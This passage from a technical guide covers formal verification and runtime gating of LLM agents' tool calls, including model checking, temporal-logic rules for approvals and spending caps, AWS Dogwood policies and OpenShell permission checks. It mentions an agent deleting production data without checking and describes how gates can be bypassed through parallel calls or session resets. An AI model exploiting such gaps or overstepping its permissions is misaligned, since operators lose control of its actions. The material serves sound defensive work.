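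The freely choosing agent also has an unrealistic advantage, because a strategy in an MDP can depend on the whole state, including the target, which no real agent can see. An upper bound on risk is still valid, since the extra knowledge only adds strategies and the maximum over a larger set can't be lower. But a search for the best strategy would find one that no real agent could follow, which deletes staging volumes immediately and leaves production volumes alone without a single check. Giaquinta and colleagues had the same problem with their drone, because a controller that knows where the hidden objects are flies straight to them. They tried partially observable MDPs, which hide part of the state from the strategy, but the software didn't scale. They instead removed the objects' positions from the state, so that whether a cell contains an object is determined only when the drone searches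 it.

We can do the same here by leaving the target undecided until the deletion. After one "staging" report and no "production" report, the volume is production with probability 0.05 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95), or about 0.005. The gate can't observe the target either, so the permitted actions may depend only on the reports and on whether the volume still exists, whatever the checker computes.

Researchers used free choice in PRISM models of agents before language models were used as agents. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes software that automatically translates an agent's program into a Markov chain or an MDP. Archibald, Calder and colleagues, in *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, did this for agents whose programmers write a library of plans and the conditions for using each. Their MDP leaves the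 choice of plan open, and the user specifies the probabilities of each action's outcomes. In both cases, the agent's program determined what the agent could do, and the translation could follow it line by line. A language model has no such program, so someone has to write the list of actions by hand. None of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues surveyed applies this kind of probabilistic model checking to the plans of language-model agents.

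### Asking the language model in every state

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, treat one particular language model as a fixed strategy. Their tool takes an MDP, a language model, a PCTL formula and two translation functions. The encoder *I* turns a state *s* into a prompt, the language model *f* answers it, and the parser *O* extracts an action from the answer:

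π(*s*) = *O*(*f*(*I*(*s*)))

The tool starts in the initial state, obtains an action this way, and adds only the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The result is a Markov chain, often much smaller than the full MDP, from which the model checker Storm computes the exact probability of a violation.

Gross and colleagues tried five small open models on three toy problems. In the first, a taxi must not run out of fuel; in the second, a trader must not go bankrupt; in the third, an agent must cross a frozen lake, a 4×4 grid with holes, where it moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. The table compares the models' probabilities of failure with those of agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in the same environment).

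| Agent | Taxi | Frozen lake | Trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's zero on the frozen lake is less impressive because the agent never reaches the goal either. Its Markov chain has only 4 states and 10 transitions, which is what one gets if the agent always answers "up" and slides back and forth along the top edge without falling in. DeepSeek's zero in the taxi holds only for the model together with its encoder and parser, because two of its answers contained no valid action and the parser substituted a default.

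These models are tiny by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of how today's agents would behave. The running times are more informative. Building and checking the frozen-lake chain for DeepSeek, a reasoning model, took over four hours for 17 states, with nearly all of that time spent generating answers. An MDP with a million states would be impractical to check this way unless the model's choices led to only a small fraction of them.

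### Determinism and memory

A Markov chain built this way describes the deployed agent only if the language model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Gross and colleagues ensured this by running the models locally with fixed random seeds. Hosted models usually don't guarantee it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that their answers vary even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most probable next token. One cause, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, is that servers process requests from different users together, and the size of the group can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines another cause, the reuse of cached computations, which can change an answer even when the server handles each request alone. Operators who run their own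 servers can make the model's answers deterministic, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35%.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much agents vary under ordinary settings by running six models ten times on each of 19 tasks. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments 0.69. Most of the differences in arguments were harmless, such as another wording of a search query. But the identifier of the volume to delete is an argument too, and there a single deviation matters. (The models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are from 2024 and 2025.)

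The method can still work when the model's answers are random, as long as the software exposes the probabilities behind each answer. A state can then have several possible actions with known probabilities, and the result is still a Markov chain. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) models text generation itself this way, as a Markov chain in PRISM. Gross and colleagues couldn't use this approach because the software that ran their models didn't expose the probabilities.

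Memory is a harder problem, because the method requires the agent to choose based on the current state alone, whereas real agents receive the whole history in their prompt. Shihab and colleagues stress that a language model may choose differently after two histories that are equivalent under the rules. The checker would then have to query the model once for every possible history. With three actions and 20 calls, there are up to 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) histories, even if each action has only one outcome.

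The alternative is to change the agent. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) replaced the history with a short summary that an ordinary program updates after each step. In two text-based simulations, one of household chores and one of science experiments, the agent did about as well as with the full history (a difference of +1.7 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3). Such an agent depends only on its summary, but the summary may still have too many possible values for a checker to go through. The agent may also behave differently from the original, so a proof about one wouldn't carry over to the other.

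In Gross (2026), a language model writes the weights of a small neural network, and the network alone then chooses the actions. Because the network has no memory and no randomness, Storm can check it directly. Two large language models produced networks for three small environments, and in all 18 runs the network attained the best possible probability. In another experiment, with a requirement about fuel reserves, one round of corrections raised a network's agreement with the optimal actions to 98.4% but made the network violate the requirement. The model checker detected the violation, and a round of feedback fixed it. The method works for tasks with a few numerical inputs, but not for an agent that has to read error messages and write commands.

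Free choice is therefore the better default for a gate. A fixed strategy gives a more precise answer about one version of one agent, but that answer no longer applies once the agent is updated or a sentence is added to its prompt. A fixed strategy can still be useful for comparing candidate models or estimating how often the gate would block a given agent.

### Merging states without understating the risk

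Designers have to merge states when a model is large, and how they merge them determines whether the result can be trusted. Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, compare three methods with a small example. Suppose an action leads to data loss with probability 0.1 from state *q* and never from state *r*, and a designer merges *q* and *r*.

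- Averaging gives the merged state a probability of 0.05.
- An interval records that the probability lies between 0 and 0.1.
- A game adds an opponent, who decides whether the merged state is really *q* or *r* before the agent acts.

Averaging guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound on the risk. An agent whose earlier choices always bring it to *q* faces a risk of 0.1, twice what the averaged model shows. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the interval and the game each give a lower and an upper value, with the true one in between. The game performed best in their experiments. A gate should rely on the upper value. *Game-Based Probabilistic Predicate Abstraction in PRISM* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) had already used such games to bound both the minimum and the maximum probability of reaching a state.

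If the running example merged staging and production targets, the bounds on the probability that a deletion destroys production data would be 0 and 1, which is safe but useless. The state therefore includes the target, even though nobody can see it. Merging "two reports", "three reports" and so on into "2 or more" loses nothing as long as no rule requires a third report. Once the target is fixed, the next report doesn't depend on how many came before, so the merged states behave identically.

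A model is conservative if everything that can really happen has a counterpart in the model that is at least as harmful. Rounding payments up and treating an unknown environment as production both meet this condition. Leaving out a danger violates it, and the three-state model does this by omitting the operators, who might misread the volume's name.

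## Writing the rules in temporal logic

The model of the staging volume includes every run the agent could produce, acceptable or not. To tell them apart, a model checker or a gate needs the rules as formulas. Here are five typical rules for an agent that manages storage, money and files:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Production data is never deleted | G ¬prod_deleted |
| No deletion without approval of the same volume | ∀*v*. G (delete(*v*) → O approve(*v*)) |
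| One approval permits one deletion | ∀*v*. G (delete(*v*) → Y (¬delete(*v*) S approve(*v*))) |
| Spending never exceeds €1,000 | G (spent ≤ 1000) |
| A written file is eventually read back | ∀*f*. G (write(*f*) → F read(*f*)) |

An expression such as delete(*v*) is true at a step if the agent deletes volume *v* at that step. G and F are "always" and "eventually", as before, and O is "once in the past". The other symbols mean the following:

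- ¬ is "not", and ∧ (used below) is "and".
- *a* → *b* is "if *a*, then *b*". It is false only when *a* holds and *b* doesn't, so a step without a deletion can't violate the approval rules.
- ∀*v* is "for every volume *v*".
- Y *a* is "at the previous step". It is false at the very first step, which has no predecessor.
- *a* S *b* is "*a* since *b*": *b* holds now or held at some earlier step, and *a* has held at every step after that, including the current one.

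LTL needs only two temporal operators, "next" and "until". *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) derives the others from these, defining F *a* as "true until *a*" and G *a* as ¬F ¬*a*, or "*a* never fails". According to the documentation of Forge, a modelling language with temporal operators, operators about the past add no expressive power but make some rules shorter. For example, the approval rule is equivalent to ¬delete(*v*) W approve(*v*), where W is the weak "until".

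### Facts about the world and facts in the trace

"Production data is never deleted" has the simplest formula of the five, but a gate can't evaluate it. Whether the data still exists depends on the state of the hosting provider's disks, and the gate has only the proposed call, the trace so far and the responses from any systems it queries. If someone has labelled the production volume "staging", a run that destroys the customers' data can produce the same trace as a harmless one, so the gate must give both the same verdict.

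An enforceable rule has to be about reports instead:

∀*v*. G (delete(*v*) → O reported_staging(*v*))

This rule is a substitute for the original, and neither implies the other. If a report is wrong, the gate can allow a deletion that destroys production, and if a check fails, it can block the deletion of a scratch copy. If a colleague deletes production through the dashboard, that violates the original rule but not the substitute, because the agent did nothing.

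The wording of the substitute also matters. "Never delete a volume reported as production" sounds similar, but it permits deleting a volume that nobody has checked. The agent in the PocketOS incident said it hadn't checked, so there may have been no report to trigger such a rule.

Agent-C, the gate in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, narrows the gap by fetching the tools' current state, but it assumes that no other process changes this state. For example, a colleague could connect a customer-facing application to a storage volume after Agent-C queries the volume's state and before the agent deletes it.

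### Why formulas must carry arguments

Without the *v*, the approval rule would be G (delete → O approve), and one approval would allow the agent to delete every volume. A single approval flag in the model would have the same effect.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that dropping arguments, which loosens rules that grant permission, can also make rules that forbid actions too strict. Its gate enforces company manuals, such as one for business travel. One rule requires a distance check before any booking. The formula tracks each pair of cities separately, so a check of Toronto–Chicago doesn't permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal. Another rule forbids flights on a route once a check has returned less than 500 km. If the formula ignored the cities, one short route would ban flights everywhere.

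A rule may also have to compare an argument with the result of an earlier call. In Agent-C's rule for a shop, the agent may open an order only after looking up the customer by email. The lookup must have succeeded, the order must exist, and the order must belong to the customer the lookup returned. Without the last condition, customers could identify themselves correctly and then read another customer's order.

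Agent-C's refund rule is less complete. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formula accepts the original method or any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card is in the customer's account, so the refund tool or another rule has to.

If the agent manages ten known volumes, engineers can replace ∀*v* with ten copies of the formula, one for each volume. This doesn't work for order numbers or file names that don't exist until the agent runs. Anand and colleagues write their formulas with placeholders and fill in the values during the run. Plain LTL can't express numeric ranges, so they use a separate solver to check constraints on numbers and text. In the travel example, the solver permits a business-class ticket only if the trace shows that there is an urgent reason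 and no economy seat on that route.

### One approval for one deletion

With the formula "once approved", an approval never expires. Suppose an operator approves deleting a volume, the agent deletes it, and the customer restores it within the provider's 48-hour undo period. If the agent tries to delete the volume again, the old approval still satisfies the formula.

| Step | Event | "Once approved" | "No deletion since approval" |
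|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator approves deleting the volume | – | – |
| 2 | Agent proposes deletion | Allow | Allow |
| 3 | Customer restores the volume | – | – |
| 4 | Agent proposes deletion again | Allow | Block |

The formula with "since" blocks step 4 because a deletion has occurred since the only approval. The formula needs Y because the step at which the gate evaluates it includes the proposed deletion. Without Y, ¬delete(*v*) would be false at every deletion, so the gate would block them all. With Y, the gate evaluates "no deletion since approval" at the previous step.

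Without past operators, the same rule has two parts: from the start of the run, no deletion may come before an approval, and after each deletion, no further deletion may come before a new approval.

Designers can add conditions to the left of "since". For example, (¬delete(*v*) ∧ ¬revoke(*v*)) S approve(*v*) lets the operator withdraw an approval. Another condition could cancel an approval when someone changes what the volume is used for, because the operator approved deleting it when it had a different use.

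However, "since" doesn't count approvals. If an operator approves twice and the agent then deletes twice, the gate blocks the second deletion because the first one came after both approvals. This hardly matters for a single volume, but if an agent collected two approvals before making two identical payments, the gate would wrongly block the second payment. A rule for such payments needs either a separate identifier for each payment or a counter.

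The order of the two sides is easy to get wrong. The syntax table in *Maris* (2025), a system that enforces privacy rules on groups of agents, explains "φ since ψ" as ψ having held since φ was true, the reverse of the usual convention. Anyone moving a rule between tools should test it on a short trace like the one above.

### Why a sum needs a counter

In plain LTL, a statement is true or false at each step, and no operator adds up amounts. A formula could in principle list the sequences of payments that stay within the limit, but even if every payment is a multiple of €100, 512 sequences add up to exactly €1,000.

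The practical solution is to make the running total part of the state. A variable called "spent" starts at 0 and increases by *a* with each payment of *a* euros. The model or the gate does this addition, so the formula only has to compare the current value with the cap.

G (spent ≤ 1000) works for a model checker, which can look at the state after every possible payment. A gate has to decide before the payment runs, so it needs a version that includes the proposed amount:

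G (pay(*a*) → spent + *a* ≤ 1000)

Here "spent" is the total before the proposed payment. This is the same correction that the irreversibility budget needed.

Sometimes two simpler rules can bound a total without a counter. Brooker (2026), an engineer at AWS, gives the example of a shop that permits only one refund per order and caps it at the purchase price. Total refunds then can't exceed total sales, even if an attacker completely controls the agent's text. This limit is much looser than a cap of €1,000, but it holds across sessions if the gate keeps a record of which orders it has refunded.

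### "Eventually" in a run that ends

LTL traditionally describes infinite sequences, in which the agent could always read the file later. But agent runs end, and on a finite trace F read(*f*) means that the agent reads the file before the run ends. A run that ends without the read therefore violates the rule.

Anand and colleagues treat ending the run as a call, named "done", so the gate can refuse it. Their gate blocks "done" while the agent has any open duty, their term for an obligation it hasn't yet fulfilled. In the travel example, the agent can't check the distance and then stop without booking the trip.

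Blocking "done" still doesn't make the agent read the file. It may keep trying to stop until it runs out of time or money, or its process may crash. Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, study enforcers that can cause some actions as well as suppress others. A gate with that ability could read the file itself. A gate that can only suppress calls could instead enforce a deadline, such as "after writing a file, don't deploy the program until you have read the file back":

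∀*f*. G (write(*f*) → (¬deploy W read(*f*)))

This is a safety property, because a violation occurs at a definite call to deploy.

Other formulas change meaning more on finite traces. "Always eventually a status report" (G F report) requires infinitely many reports on an infinite trace. On a finite trace, it only requires a report at the last step, because no later step could contain one. An agent could work silently for hours and comply by reporting at the end. A rule requiring regular reports must therefore state an explicit interval.

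Model checkers such as PRISM use infinite sequences, but this causes no conflict for the read-back rule if a finished agent keeps choosing "stop", as it does in the model of the staging volume. An agent that stops without reading its file then never reads it, so the formula fails under both interpretations.

The rule also doesn't require the file to have the right contents. Adding the contents *c* as an argument gives write(*f*, *c*) → F read(*f*, *c*), which requires a read to return what the agent wrote. But a run that writes a draft, overwrites it and then reads the final version would violate this version of the rule, because the agent never reads the draft.

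### Two rules and a bound for the staging volume

Two candidate rules for the running example use the reports from the agent's checks:

- Rule A: the agent may delete the volume only after two "staging" reports.
- Rule B: rule A, and no check has ever reported "production".

Let *s* stand for a "staging" report and *p* for a "production" report. As formulas over the trace, the rules are:

A: G (delete → O (*s* ∧ Y O *s*))

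B: G (delete → (O (*s* ∧ Y O *s*) ∧ ¬O *p*))

O (*s* ∧ Y O *s*) means that a "staging" report occurred at some step and another occurred at an earlier step. The Y prevents one report from counting twice. The formulas have no arguments because the model contains only one volume. A real gate would need *v* in every term. Otherwise, one report on each of two volumes would permit deleting either.

The model's variables *n* ("staging" reports, up to 2), *r* (any "production" report) and *d* (deletion) already record what these formulas need to know about the past, so the rules become much simpler:

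A: G (*d* = 1 → *n* = 2)

B: G (*d* = 1 → (*n* = 2 ∧ *r* = 0))

The two versions agree because the agent can't run any more checks after the deletion, so *n* and *r* keep the values they had when it took place.

Both rules are safety properties. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues explain that every LTL safety formula has a finite automaton that recognises exactly the traces that have irreversibly violated it. An automaton is a machine that reads the trace one step at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed set. Rule B needs only five states: no "staging" reports yet, one "staging" report, at least two "staging" reports, a "production" report seen, and rule violated.

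Suppose the checks return "production", "staging" and "staging", and the agent then deletes the volume. This satisfies rule A but violates rule B. Rule A therefore permits an agent to repeat the check until it has the two reports it wants. Rule B doesn't, but a single mistaken "production" report would block the deletion of a scratch copy for good. (In this model a staging volume never produces such a report, though a real check might.)

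Neither rule mentions whether the volume really is production. That appears only in the requirement on the outcome:

P≤0.001 [F prod_deleted]

Here prod_deleted holds in every state where the target is production and the volume has been deleted (*t* = 1 and *d* = 1). The bound must hold for every strategy that the gate still permits.

Only a gate that forbids deletion altogether would satisfy the stricter rule G ¬prod_deleted, which has no probabilities. Two wrong reports in a row are possible in the model, so a gate that ever allows a deletion on the basis of reports would violate the rule. Koohestani (2025) argues more generally in *AgentGuard* that for systems as unpredictable as agents, the useful question is how probable a failure is, not whether one can happen.

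A gate can enforce rule A or rule B call by call, because both depend only on the trace. It can't enforce the bound that way, because a probability of 0.001 isn't a property of any single trace. A model checker has to determine whether the rule keeps the risk below the bound, using the model's error rates to relate the reports to the real target.

The 0.001 requirement is invented and may be too lenient. It applies to each request, so an agent that handles 1,000 independent requests a year at exactly this risk would have a 63% chance of destroying production data at least once. It also averages over all requests, including harmless ones. Only 5% of the requests in the model refer to production, so the agent could delete the data in 2% of those and still meet the requirement.

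Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead set a minimum probability of satisfying a safety formula, so the requirement above becomes P≥0.999 [G ¬prod_deleted]. They also require this minimum to hold for the worst values within a set of possible transition probabilities, which would cover a check whose error rate is uncertain.

### Dogwood

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language for rules about sequences of tool calls. It extends Cedar, an AWS language whose rules apply to one request at a time. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* reports that Dogwood's temporal conditions build on metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means formulas can carry arguments and quantify over them, and "metric" means operators can have time limits. The logic is older than language-model agents. *From Complex Event Processing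 to Simple Event Processing* (2017) describes MonPoly, a tool that evaluates such formulas on event logs and can compute sums and averages.

In Dogwood, "once in the past" becomes "formerly within", followed by a time limit. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of a sale of shares that requires approval for the same stock and the same number of shares within the past hour. Adapted to volumes, it would look like this:

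```
permit (principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"DeleteVolume", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"ApproveDeletion"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      input.volume: context.input.volume,
      output.approved: true }
};
```

The line with "input.volume" serves the same purpose as *v* in the formula by requiring the approved volume to match the one in the current request. The last condition requires that the operator approved the request, since a completed call to the approval tool could also return a refusal.

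AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* explains that Dogwood records a request when the gate authorises a call, a response when the tool finishes successfully, and an error when the gate denies the call or the tool fails. A spending rule can add up either requests or responses, and the choice matters when an agent sends several calls at once. In AWS's example, the cap is $5,000 and three transfers of $2,000 each arrive before any has finished.

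| Transfer | Completed so far (responses) | Verdict | Requested so far (requests) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $2,000 | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second $2,000 | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third $2,000 | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Deny |

The rule that sums responses lets $6,000 through, even though it works correctly when transfers come one after another. Summing requests can overstate the total because it includes transfers that the gate allowed but the bank then rejected. For a spending cap, overstating the total is better than understating it.

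AWS's pattern for single-use approvals appears to have the weakness that AWS warns about in its spending example. The rule allows a transfer if no transfer has completed since the last approval, so only a response uses up the approval. Two transfers sent together would both be allowed under the same approval. Checking for requests instead of responses wouldn't work alone, because Dogwood includes the current request in the history, so every transfer would block itself. The Y in the formula for deletions solves this by excluding the current step. A failed deletion would still use up its approval, and the agent would have to ask again.

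A hosted Dogwood rule also covers less history than the formulas above. AWS limits each time window to 24 hours and evaluates each session separately. Whoever calls the gateway supplies the session identifier, so AWS warns that a caller can reset a limit by starting a new session. When the history disappears, a rule that requires an earlier approval becomes stricter because the approval is gone too, while a rule that forbids an action because of an earlier event becomes weaker. Under rule B, for example, a "production" report from an earlier session would no longer prevent the deletion.

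The fifth rule, about reading files back, has no counterpart in Dogwood yet. According to InfoQ, AWS plans to add liveness properties later.

AWS states two main drawbacks. The system has to store the history of events, and evaluating a rule can take longer as the log grows. The log also needs authenticated events and reliable timestamps. The larger drawback is that temporal conditions don't support the automated analysis available for Cedar, which can prove facts about a set of rules before anyone deploys it. NVIDIA chose Cedar for its agent sandbox partly because of this analysis. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) explains that a program can always decide how two Cedar policies compare. AWS made Dogwood a separate language so that plain Cedar would keep this advantage.

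Some of the loss is unavoidable. A program can always decide whether a set of plain LTL formulas contradicts itself, but no program can do so for every set of formulas that quantify over arguments across time. If the arguments come from a fixed list, such as ten known volumes, the problem is decidable.

In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that uses automated reasoning to find conflicting rules and unintended access before it deploys policies to the same gateway. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) doesn't mention temporal conditions among the things Greenlight analyses, so teams that use these conditions should test those rules separately.

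## Checking that the formal rules say what was meant

A model checker can prove a formula that isn't the rule anyone wanted, and the proof will still be correct. Take the rule "never delete a production volume without approval", written as:

∀*v*. G ((delete(*v*) ∧ env(*v*) = "production") → O approve(*v*))

Suppose the hosting provider labels this environment "prod", and the model uses the provider's labels. The part before the arrow is then false at every step, so no run can violate the formula. The model checker reports that the specification holds in every run, including runs that delete production data without asking anyone, and a gate that enforces the formula allows those runs. A rule that holds only because its condition never occurs is called vacuous.

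### How accurately language models translate rules

Language models often write the formulas because few people who know a company's rules can write temporal logic. These formulas usually pass the formal tool's own checks, but that is weak evidence that they express the intended rules.

An early measurement comes from *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark for translating descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a language that automated planners read. GPT-4o's translations were valid and looked correct in 94.4% of cases, but only 24.8% were correct. Dantas and colleagues give 34.2% as the upper end of the range on one such benchmark. These figures are now out of date, since the model is from 2024. The problems also come from three toy domains, such as stacking blocks, and they describe a starting situation and a goal, whereas a safety rule limits what may happen along the way.

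Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, collect newer results on related tasks. (They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification.)

| Task | Passes the tool's checks | Means the right thing |
|---|---|---|
| Planning problems in PDDL (2024) | 94.4% | 24.8% |
| Graduate-level mathematics in Lean | 89.5% | 60.5% |
| Models of existing software in TLA+ | Nearly 100% | About 46% |

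Lean is a language for proofs that a computer can check, and TLA+ is a language for modelling systems. The three tasks differ too much to show progress over time, and none involves rules for agents. A rule such as "no refund before approval" is much shorter than a graduate-level theorem, so models may translate it more reliably. But the rule depends more on facts outside the text, such as which calls count as a refund.

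Two of the failures that Tolmach and Klaus describe could easily happen with company rules. In the first, researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of Etcd, a database that uses a published protocol called Raft to keep its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the Raft paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. An AI asked to formalise one shop's refund policy might likewise write down a typical refund policy instead.

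In the second, researchers gave a translation model a deliberately false statement: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The model's Lean version declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition never holds and the false statement can be proved, just like the rule about "production". The researchers found such silent corrections in every fine-tuned translator they tested, and most of all in those that were best at translating correct statements. Company manuals contain mistakes too, and if a translator silently corrects one, the manual's owner won't see a question that they should answer.

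Having a second language model check the rules isn't a sufficient safeguard. Tolmach and Klaus report that in a study of specifications for Verus, a program verification tool, language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

AWS advertises a much higher figure, "up to 99%", for its Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a model's written answers, rather than its tool calls, with a formal policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) presents the figure as accuracy at detecting correct answers, and *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* ties it to unambiguous translations. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well the policy matches its source document. AWS acknowledges in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the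 results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy.

### Reviewing each clause

The easiest check is to compare the original rule with the formula phrase by phrase. The formula must include every condition in the text and nothing that the text doesn't support. This would catch the gap in Agent-C's refund rule, whose formula omits the requirement that the gift card be in the customer's account.

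AWS's Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document, which makes it easier to compare the formal rules with the original text. The reviewer should be someone who applies the rule at work, helped by someone who can read the formula. For "no deletion without approval", they would have to decide who can approve, whether overwriting counts as deletion, and whether an approval for a volume also covers its backups.

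Some clauses cannot be written as formal rules. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) ("AWS launches Greenlight"), the analyst Shashi Bellamkonda points out that a finance department can cap refunds, but an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers needs a person to interpret it. Reviewers should mark such clauses as unenforced so that nobody assumes the gate covers them.

Reviewers can't find a rule that is missing from the document, and they overlook small errors in formulas they expect to be right.

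### Traces that must pass or fail

Example traces catch many of those small errors. Someone who knows the rule writes short traces and decides what the gate should do in each, preferably before seeing the formula. A good set contains one acceptable trace and, for each condition, a trace that breaks only that condition.

Rule B for the staging volume allows deletion only if there have been two "staging" reports (*s*) and no "production" report (*p*). Its formula is G (delete → (O (*s* ∧ Y O *s*) ∧ ¬O *p*)). The table compares it with two faulty versions, one without the Y and one with ¬*p* in place of ¬O *p*.

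| Trace | Intended verdict | Rule B | Without Y | With ¬*p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s*, *s*, delete | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| *s*, delete | Block | Block | Allow (wrong) | Block |
| *p*, *s*, *s*, delete | Block | Block | Block | Allow (wrong) |

Without the Y, one report counts twice. With ¬*p*, the formula only requires that the deletion step itself isn't a "production" report, which is always true. The first trace doesn't reveal either fault, but it would expose a formula that blocks everything. If the formula has arguments, the set of traces also needs one in which one volume is approved and another is deleted.

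When a policy fails such tests, AWS's iterative refinement revises it until it passes. This saves work, but Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) warns that an AI agent can fit a policy so closely to the existing tests that it fails in production. A team can reduce this risk by withholding some traces from the translating model. The team also shouldn't let one model write both the formula and the expected verdicts, because the same misreading could then appear in both.

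Even a large set of traces covers only situations that someone thought of.

### Contradictory and vacuous rules

Rules from different departments can conflict. Suppose one rule requires a backup before any deletion, and another forbids the agent from copying data from a staging volume. If copying is the only way to make a backup, the agent can never delete a staging volume.

Simply asking a program whether the rules contradict each other won't reveal this. An agent that does nothing satisfies both rules, so they are formally consistent. The query has to include the work that the agent is supposed to do:

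backup rule ∧ copying rule ∧ F delete(*v*)

If no run of the model satisfies this formula, the rules make the task impossible. A team should run such a query for every task the agent must be able to complete.

The test for vacuity is similar. For the rule that opened this section, the query is F (delete(*v*) ∧ env(*v*) = "production"). If no run satisfies it, the rule never applies. This test works only if the model lists the labels the provider uses. A solver that treats the environment as arbitrary text will accept "production" as a possible value and report no problem, even if the provider never uses that label.

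AWS runs related checks when it translates natural language into Cedar. According to AWS, the analysis finds policies that allow everything, deny everything, or contain conditions that nothing can meet.

A formula can pass these tests and still be wrong. For example, if the approval rule uses F instead of O, it allows an approval to arrive after the deletion, but it is still consistent with the other rules and applies to real deletions.

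### Queries over the whole policy set

Rules that look reasonable one at a time can still allow the wrong thing together. An SMT solver can search for such cases. It takes a formula with unknowns, such as the fields of a request, and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. (It may also fail to reach an answer.)

Google's example is a policy for admitting software to a production system. The gate uses the first line that matches:

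1. If the request is privileged and concerns production, allow it.
2. If the requester is an administrator or has an approval, allow it.
3. Otherwise, deny it.

Policy writers also state an invariant, a requirement that the policy as a whole must meet. In this example, the invariant is that a request from a non-administrator without an approval is always denied. The solver looks for a request that breaks the invariant and finds a privileged production request with no approval, from a user who belongs to no groups. The first line allows this request before the second line can require an approval.

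A solver can also compare two versions of a rule. In another of Google's examples, a rule allows ports 80 and 443 in production only. An agent rewrites it as "production and port 80, or port 443". Since "and" binds more tightly than "or", the new version allows port 443 everywhere, and the solver finds a non-production request to port 443 that only the new version allows. For a new rule, two people can each translate it independently. If the solver finds a request on which their formulas give different verdicts, the rule's owner decides which is right.

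Google's tool returns "Inconclusive" when a possible violation depends on a custom function that it can't interpret. Google does this to avoid false alarms, but a team should treat that result as an unfinished check rather than a pass.

These queries concern one request at a time. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) proves invariants about sequences of actions, such as that an agent never accesses the network after reading a sensitive file. The policy is written in Lean, and the monitor runs the same definition that the proof is about, so no translation error can arise between them. But people still have to write the invariant, and they can get it wrong, as with any other formula.

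### A containment query in OpenShell

During a long task, an agent in OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, may ask for access that its current policy doesn't include. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) introduces formal methods as a way to reason about such permission changes. OpenShell's *Maximum Policy Envelope Spike* describes a prototype in which a security team approves a maximum policy once, and the solver Z3 then checks whether each proposed policy stays within it.

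The query is:

∃*x*. candidate(*x*) ∧ ¬maximum(*x*)

∃*x* means "there is an *x*". Here *x* is a network request, defined by its sending program, host, port, protocol layer, method and path. Z3 therefore searches for a request that the candidate policy allows and the maximum doesn't.

In one of the prototype's examples, the maximum lets GitHub's command-line program read the issues of one project. The agent proposes something broader:

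| Field | Maximum | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Program | `/usr/bin/gh` | `/usr/bin/gh` |
| Host and port | `api.github.com`, 443 | `api.github.com`, 443 |
| Method | `GET` | `GET` |
| Path | `/repos/NVIDIA/OpenShell/issues/*` | `/repos/NVIDIA/**` |

The policies differ only in the path, so Z3 has to find a path that matches the second pattern but not the first. It returns `/repos/NVIDIA/`, and the prover rejects the candidate. This request looks harmless, but a counterexample shows only that the candidate is too broad, not how much damage it could do. The same pattern also covers every other NVIDIA project on GitHub that the agent's account can read.

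If the agent instead proposes the single path `/repos/NVIDIA/OpenShell/issues/123`, then *x* must have that path and fall outside the maximum. That is impossible because the path matches the maximum's pattern. Z3 finds no solution, which proves the candidate is within the maximum. For patterns, such a proof covers infinitely many paths, which no finite set of tests could do.

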